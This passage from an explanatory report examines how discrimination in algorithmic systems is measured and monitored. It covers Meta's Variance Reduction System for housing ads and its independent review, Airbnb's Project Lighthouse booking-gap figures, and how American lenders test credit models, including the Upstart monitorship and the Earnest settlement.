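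The parties settled at once. Meta agreed to drop the tool for housing ads, not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits, and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act at the time. It also agreed to build a system that would bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. If the department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

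The lawsuit covered all seven traits in the Act. The new system, which Meta calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), corrects only for sex and for estimated race and ethnicity.

### How the system measures and adjusts an audience

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

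variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, and the ad's impressions go 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. (The statistical term "variance" means something else.)

The baseline counts impressions, so people who see more ads count for more. If half of the eligible people are women and they see three ads for every two that men see, the eligible ratio for women is 60 percent.

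For race, the sum runs over four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else), so the total can stay low even when a small group loses a large part of its share. Suppose the eligible ratios are 12 percent Black, 18 percent Hispanic, 60 percent white and 10 percent other, and the delivery ratios are 6, 16, 68 and 10 percent. The variance is ½ × (6 + 2 + 8 + 0), or 8 percent, which is within the settlement's looser limit of 10 percent, even though Black users saw the ad half as often as they would have at the baseline ratio.

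The system changes an ad's audience by changing its bid. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. An ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a rating of the ad's quality. Meta's software usually sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10, a 2 percent chance of a response and a quality rating of 0.05. It scores 0.25 and loses to an ad that scores 0.28. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, the apartment ad scores 0.29 and wins.

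Once enough people have seen an ad, the system measures the variance repeatedly while the ad runs. A machine-learning module then predicts whether raising or lowering the bid for a particular viewer would reduce the variance. The module receives only the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, not the viewer's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' own profiles and estimates race with BISG, assigning a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50 percent.

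### The targets and the results

Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit of 10 or 5 percent. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court a schedule of coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. Meta reported its coverage every four months, and the independent reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, checked each report. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority of housing ads. Each cell gives the target and then the result, in percent.

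| Four months ending | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Estimated race, within 10% | Estimated race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 82.6 / 89.7 | 73.2 / 81.6 | 72.2 / 77.2 | 54.3 / 56.7 |
| August 2023 | 87.2 / 94.5 | 79.1 / 89.1 | 76.1 / 81.0 | 57.5 / 61.6 |
| December 2023 | 91.7 / 94.8 | 84.5 / 86.9 | 81.0 / 82.3 | 61.0 / 63.4 |
| April 2024 | 91.7 / 95.5 | 84.5 / 87.5 | 81.0 / 82.9 | 61.0 / 64.3 |
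| August 2024 | 91.7 / 95.1 | 84.5 / 89.0 | 81.0 / 85.5 | 61.0 / 68.8 |

A separate set of slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met all 40 targets over the five periods. Its smallest margin was 1.2 points, for estimated race among ads with at least 300 impressions in late 2023.

The targets allowed considerable variance. In the last period, about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10 percent, and nearly a third were above 5 percent. The results were compared with the targets and not with the old delivery software, so they cannot show how much difference the new system made.

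### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. For each ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta supplied a coded identifier, the impressions each group in the eligible audience had received, the impressions of the ad each group had received, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's in every comparison. The matching results confirm Meta's arithmetic, but the review could not reveal an error in the counts, because Guidehouse had no records of individual users, ran no test ads and received no cost data.

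To check the steps before the totals, Guidehouse had Meta process a set of invented users and ads. It did this partly to measure the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to its race estimates to keep individuals from being identified. Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), gives an average variance of 5.0 percent without the noise and 6.7 percent with it. Coverage at the 5 percent limit fell from 54.2 to 32.9 percent, so on this evidence the noise makes Meta look worse than it is.

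The noise also makes the figure for a single landlord's ad too unreliable to judge that ad. Meta processed the invented data 30 times, and one ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent although its impressions never changed. Coverage across all the ads at the 5 percent limit stayed between 30.1 and 35.0 percent, so the published totals can still be informative.

Sampling can overstate Meta's results. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. In Guidehouse's second report (2023), 43.6 percent of the invented ads were within 5 percent on race when Guidehouse used Meta's samples, which were then limited to 5,000 users, compared with 39.2 percent when it used the whole eligible audience. An overstatement of 4.4 points would exceed the 2.4-point margin by which Meta met the same target in late 2023. But real ads may behave differently from invented ones, and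 the noise biases the results against Meta. Guidehouse accepted the method because the agreement on targets had specified a sample.

The repeated checks turned up faults. While looking into the results of Guidehouse's sampling test, Meta discovered that its software was returning samples that were too small. In its third report (2024), Guidehouse found that about a tenth of the samples drawn between November 24 and December 31, 2023 contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta had no such data for the rest of the four months, so Guidehouse extrapolated and concluded that the possible error was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. In its fourth report (2024), Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as credit or employment ads. Meta still met the targets when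 Guidehouse added them back.

### Paired advertisements

In a paired-ad test, a researcher buys two ads with the same budget and targeting and compares who sees them. Any difference in audience comes from the platform's software, not the advertiser's choices. Earlier audits ran ads for different opportunities, such as two jobs, at the same time and with the same target audience. Imana and colleagues instead ran two copies of the same ad, one with the VRS and one without.

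The researchers switched the system on by labeling an ad as a housing ad. Meta's rules require advertisers to label real housing ads, so they could not use those. They advertised a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose voters so that a viewer's location indicated their race. Six ads, two traits and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

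Without the system, the racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so the system had little to correct.

The fall in racial variance depends on an estimated baseline, because outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios. The researchers used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system, which was 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, so those ads were almost bound to look close to the baseline. The raw audiences are firmer evidence. The hair ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent Black with it, which is also closer to an even split.

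For the same money, the ads with the system reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 percent more. The two copies had to go to separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so they faced different competition from other advertisers. This adds random variation, but it should not consistently favor one copy because the audiences were drawn randomly.

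Meta had also extended the system to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as a credit or employment ad, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black, and its variance stayed above 10 percent. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker than the one with legal targets.

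The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not do this themselves because the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers that kind of targeting. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget itself. This would probably carry more legal risk than the current system, since Meta would be allocating money according to each user's estimated race.

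### Objections to the settlement's measure

The evaluation's main objection is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an apartment ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both sexes receive 100 impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50/50, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman saw the ad.

Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using Meta's published figures for nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The final target allows 19 percent of larger ads to exceed the 10 percent limit on racial variance. If those were the biggest ads, they would account for 79 percent of all impressions, compared with 19 percent if they were chosen at random. The researchers say the settlement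 permits Meta to favor smaller ads in this way, but they don't claim that it does. They recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes and having the reviewer check which ads exceed the limit.

A platform can also reach equality by showing an ad to fewer people. If an ad has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, cutting the men's figure to 400 brings the variance to zero without showing the ad to any more women. Something similar happened in four of the experiments' six comparisons that used the hair ad, where both groups saw less of it with the system on.

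*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of the evaluation for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of traits, such as being a Black woman.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, presented the system as progress, writing that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving but that the company could not wait for a consensus. Austin stressed that the system protects privacy by using only aggregate estimates of race. Austin also noted that Meta already barred housing, employment and credit advertisers from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code in the United States and Canada. The post predates Imana and colleagues' evaluation, so it does not address their findings on reach and cost.

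### After the court's oversight

Public reporting on Meta's compliance stopped well before the oversight ended. The department's case page on the Meta lawsuit lists five reports. The fifth (2024) covers May to August 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December. The department last updated the page on January 21, 2025, and the federal prosecutors last updated their own page of compliance updates (2025) three days later. Based on the previous year's timetable, the next report was due around March 2025. Five full reporting periods passed between August 2024 and June 27, 2026 without a report appearing on the case page. Guidehouse may have kept reviewing Meta's figures privately, but outsiders can follow the results for only 20 months of an agreement that set targets for more than 41 months.

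Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what happened to the system once the court's oversight was due to end. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded in August 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to declare when an ad is for housing, employment or credit. The declaration switches the system on, but Meta also uses it to restrict targeting, so the rule is weak evidence that the system still runs. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired-ad test, which needs only an ordinary advertising account and a small budget.

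### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, started Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure whether guests' experiences in the United States differ by race. It developed the project with guidance from civil rights and privacy organizations. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) describes the main measure, the booking success rate, which is the share of guests whose reservations are confirmed after they click "Reserve."

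Airbnb estimates perceived race, the race that other people would probably assign to a guest, from the guest's first name and profile photo. Perceived race is arguably the right thing to measure, since a host who discriminates reacts to what the name and photo suggest. Unlike BISG, this method also doesn't rely on home addresses.

Fortune (2022) reported the results for a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021.

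| Perceived race | Booking success rate, 2021 | Unsuccessful requests |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Latino | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Black | 91.4% | 8.6% |

The 2.7-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample this size. If a tenth of the requests came from guests perceived as Black, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.97, which would pass any of the usual thresholds, but Black guests' requests failed about 1.5 times as often as white guests' requests. The figures are not adjusted for differences in what guests asked for or in their history on the platform, so they do not show how much of the gap came from hosts' prejudice.

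According to its announcement of the update, Airbnb then looked for the causes of these gaps and made several changes to its platform to raise success rates for everyone. Airbnb reports in its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) that success rates have since risen for every group and the gaps have narrowed, "thanks in part" to its changes.

A gap can narrow in percentage points without any change in relative treatment. Suppose the share of unsuccessful requests halved for everyone, to 4.3 percent for Black guests and about 3 percent for white guests. The gap would shrink from 2.7 to about 1.4 points, but Black guests' requests would still fail about 1.5 times as often. More Black guests would get a place to stay, which is a gain, but it would not mean that hosts were treating guests more equally. Comparing two years also cannot separate the effect of Airbnb's changes from the effect of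 a weaker travel market, in which hosts turn fewer people away.

Nobody outside Airbnb can readily check these figures. Airbnb chooses the measure, draws the sample, judges each guest's perceived race and writes the report, and no settlement sets a target for it to meet. According to Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), the company analyzes trends in aggregate and does not link perceived race to particular people or accounts. This protects guests but would make it hard for an auditor to check the classifications later. Researchers could test hosts for unequal treatment by sending them paired requests under different names, but they could not calculate the booking success rate, because only Airbnb has the records of everyone who clicked "Reserve."

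## How lenders monitor their credit models

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but they rarely publish the results, and regulators keep their examinations of lenders confidential. Outsiders have to rely on interviews with the people who do the testing and on a few cases in which an outsider examined a lender's model and reported on it.

The interview study by Black and colleagues is the first of its kind. The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners through their professional networks and referrals. The 35 who took part came from dozens of organizations and spoke for up to an hour each. The researchers promised not to identify them or their employers, which probably made participants more candid but also means that nobody can check their accounts.

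Such a sample can show that a practice exists and that lenders differ, but not how common the practice is. The researchers interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and people willing to discuss this work may come from lenders that take it more seriously than most.

### Testing a new model

Suppose a lender has built a new model to approve car loans. Its fair lending team first rates the model's risk, which depends mostly on how directly its output affects customers. A model that approves loans gets the most thorough tests.

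The team then reviews the input variables. Some lenders sort them into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear connection to creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and the lender bans red ones. Many lenders also test whether a variable is highly correlated with a protected trait.

Next, the team compares outcomes between groups, usually with the adverse impact ratio or the standardized mean difference. Many participants described BISG as the industry's standard way to estimate race, and one attributed its wide use to a CFPB paper on the method. Because regulators accept the estimates, lenders have little reason to ask applicants their race, even where they are allowed to. Lenders tend to test only for race and sex. One engineer said lenders had little interest in testing for other protected traits because regulators seemed satisfied.

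If the disparity is large enough, the team looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants described a drop-one search, in which the team removes one variable, retrains the model, measures its accuracy and disparity, and puts the variable back before removing the next. For a model with 30 variables, this produces 30 candidates out of more than a billion possible combinations. Variables can also stand in for each other. If the car loan model uses both the applicant's postcode and the dealer's, removing either one leaves much of the same information in the model. Several participants considered the method outdated for complex models.

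A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the original. This search is far more likely to find an improvement, but when a model is picked from thousands, its low disparity is probably partly due to luck, so the lender should measure it again on new applicants. A change that helps one group can also hurt another, and one engineer described having to meet requirements for many groups at once.

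If the lender launches the model despite a disparity, it usually writes a justification for regulators that lists the variables, the test results and its reasons for rejecting any alternatives. Some lenders train thousands of candidate models, but one lawyer's bank often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data because its staff were not sure what they would change.

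### Checks after launch

Nearly all the testing that participants described takes place before launch. The findings include no schedule for repeating the disparity tests on a deployed model, although the researchers' questions for regulators included how often lenders run them. Lenders monitor the accuracy of deployed models and retrain those that deteriorate. In the first drift example, only the mix of applicants changed, so a lender that retested for disparities only when it changed the model would not have noticed the falling ratio.

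For a time, regulators expected more of lenders. NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders, FinTechs on Notice* reports that Patrice Ficklin, then head of fair lending at the CFPB, said at a 2023 conference that lenders should test their models both before launch and throughout their operation.

### How much accuracy to give up

An alternative model is useful only if the lender will accept it, and lenders have no common standard for how much performance they will sacrifice. Participants said that the business side makes the decision, with advice from the fair lending team. An executive can reject the alternative and accept the legal risk.

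One common performance measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS). If a cut-off score rejects 70 percent of the people who would default and 20 percent of those who would repay, the gap between the two rates is 0.50. KS is the largest such gap at any cut-off. One consultant described modelers who had a model with a KS of 0.50 and refused to consider alternatives that scored 0.48 or 0.49. Another said modelers would call a change of one millionth in a similar measure meaningful.

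The first consultant complained that lenders let a model lose 2.5 or 5 percent of its performance to drift before they retrain it. A 5 percent limit would allow a model with a KS of 0.50 to fall to 0.475, so both rejected alternatives would have been good enough to stay in use. The lender could reply that the losses add up, since a model that starts at 0.49 and loses 5 percent falls to about 0.466. Still, a lender that runs a model at 0.475 for months will struggle to argue that a model at 0.49 cannot serve its business.

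### The wall between builders and testers

Many lenders do not let the people who build a model see data on applicants' race, for fear that using it would be disparate treatment. A separate team tests the model. At some lenders, the builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer said the testers would tell the builders to change a model, and the builders would have to guess what was wrong with it. Another engineer left a company partly because of this arrangement.

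Some lenders have loosened the rule. One gives its model builders a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could in effect tune it by race. At others, one team builds the most accurate model it can, records it as finished, and only then tests for disparities. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal risk of using racial data to reduce a disparity.

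A strict wall would also make monitoring harder after launch. An alert that a gap is widening is of little use if the people who can fix the model cannot find out which group it affects.

### The dispute at Upstart

The public reports by Upstart's monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, contain the figures that the interviews lack. Before Relman Colfax started testing, Upstart had changed how its model used education. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and began grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same racial group. If graduates of these colleges average $50,000 and graduates of one of them average $55,000, the model treats that college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges.

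Relman Colfax looked for alternatives only when a disparity failed its thresholds. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 limit in the first and third quarters of 2021 and in the first quarter of 2022. The ratio for Hispanic applicants was favorable in early 2021 and unfavorable a year later, though still above 0.90. The model or the applicants may have changed, or the method may have differed, since the monitor calculated the first figure and Upstart reported the second.

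The third report (2022) by Relman Colfax compares two alternatives with Upstart's original model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | improves | improves to at least 0.90 |
| Number of applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

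Upstart would earn more from either alternative because it collects a fee on each loan, but its lenders and investors would bear the losses. The estimated losses may be too high because they assume that the original model predicts perfectly, whereas the monitor found that it overestimated defaults. The public report does not include the original model's error, so outsiders cannot tell what proportion of that error 4.8 points represents.

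Relman Colfax, the monitor, and Upstart disagreed about how to decide whether an alternative model was accurate enough. To estimate the original model's error, they trained it on four fifths of the loans and measured its error on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been left out once. The average of the five errors had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it launched the model, so Upstart should accept any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. That rule admitted Model 2 and excluded Model 4.

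Upstart instead compared both models on the same sets of loans and tested whether one was consistently worse. The errors below are invented, but their standard error is the one the monitor found.

| Set of loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 475 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 535 | 505 |

The monitor would accept this alternative because 505 is within 10 points of 500. Upstart would reject it because it is worse every time.

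Upstart's comparison is the better test of which model is more accurate, since some sets of loans are harder for both models to predict. But it does not show whether a 5-point difference matters to the business. The monitor tried to answer that question, but its limit was a poor measure of business harm because it was based on a standard error. A standard error shrinks when the analyst uses more sets of loans, while the cost of a prediction error stays the same. The monitor calculated that with 15 sets the limit would be about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just meet.

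The monitor found more support for its position in an experiment with later loans. It trained a simplified model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative was more accurate in two of five subsets. A small accuracy advantage in development may therefore disappear once conditions change. The evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose the alternative's variables and had no repayment records for people Upstart had refused.

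Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never settled the question. In its final report (2024), Relman Colfax said Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and had improved the tests it ran before every model update. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's standard, arguing that its business depended on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative model, because the original has been tuned for accuracy from the start.

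Upstart had also developed a new search method, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and sends it corrections. It planned to use this method to reduce approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs, and to keep using an older method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not verify how well the new method worked. Upstart offered to design a program, permitted by the credit statute, with lower interest rates for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

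After an earlier finding of lower approval rates for Black applicants, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities," according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may explain the disparity, but that does not show whether another model could reduce it with acceptable tradeoffs.

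The final report urges lenders to test models regularly while they are in use and to examine their marketing. If a lender advertises mainly to people who are likely to qualify, its approval rates can look equal across groups because many disadvantaged people never apply.

### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

In its case against the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. According to the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest stopped using college default rates in its refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

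The document also alleges that Earnest designed a later model to reproduce decisions from its refinancing business. A model built this way can preserve a disparity even after the lender removes the variable that caused it. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) notes that Earnest denied the allegations.

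The settlement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models every year and to identify events that call for extra tests. Its examples are a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry practice. The examples don't include a shift in the mix of applicants, so a disparity that grew only because of such a shift could go unnoticed until the next annual test. The testing clause also sets no limit on how large a disparity may be.

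The record-keeping rules are more useful for monitoring. For each model, Earnest must keep a record of the algorithm, training data, settings and dates of use. For each application, it must keep the inputs, prediction, decision, price and any repayment history. With these records, it could run an old model on current applicants to separate the effects of an update from those of drift. Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

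### If regulators stop examining for disparate impact

Most of the interview evidence suggests that testing would decline. Bank regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, and participants told Black and colleagues that these examinations influenced their work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer's bank documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. A consultant who knew the insurance industry, which did not regularly test for bias, expected insurers to start only if the law required it. Another lawyer warned that testing without a legal duty could increase a company's legal risk, presumably because the results could help a plaintiff.

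The CFPB has already stopped such examinations. The interviews took place before it removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so they record what people expected or feared, not what lenders have done since. On December 1, 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the American Bankers Association had filed a court brief supporting the new rule, but a bank can oppose disparate impact liability and still test its models.

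The best evidence that other pressures can work comes from lawsuits. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, collected fair lending legal actions from 1991 to 2023. After settlements over discrimination against Black borrowers, the lenders significantly reduced their denial rates for Black applicants, by enough to offset their earlier gap with competitors. Banks in the same city that had not been sued also showed signs of change. These findings give reason to think lawsuits matter more than the interviews imply. One lawyer in the interviews also described using news of a settlement to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. However, the study measured lending decisions, not whether lenders tested their models, and its cases come from years when regulators were also examining lenders.

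States can also put pressure on lenders. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), an alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, presented the Earnest settlement as a sign that disparate impact remained a risk for lenders despite the federal retreat. Upstart accepted its monitor without a regulator's order, after pressure from advocacy groups and questions from senators. That pressure led to better tests, but to no agreement to give up any accuracy.

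Lenders are therefore likely to keep some parts of their programs longer than others. Disparate treatment is still illegal for every kind of loan, so they have a strong reason to keep reviewing input variables. They are more likely to drop the search for less discriminatory alternatives, because it can reduce accuracy and its legal basis is disparate impact. Mortgage lenders have more reason to continue it, since the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims. Tenant screening companies are covered by the same Act but have no tradition of routine federal examinations, so their testing already depends on lawsuits, state enforcement and their own choices.
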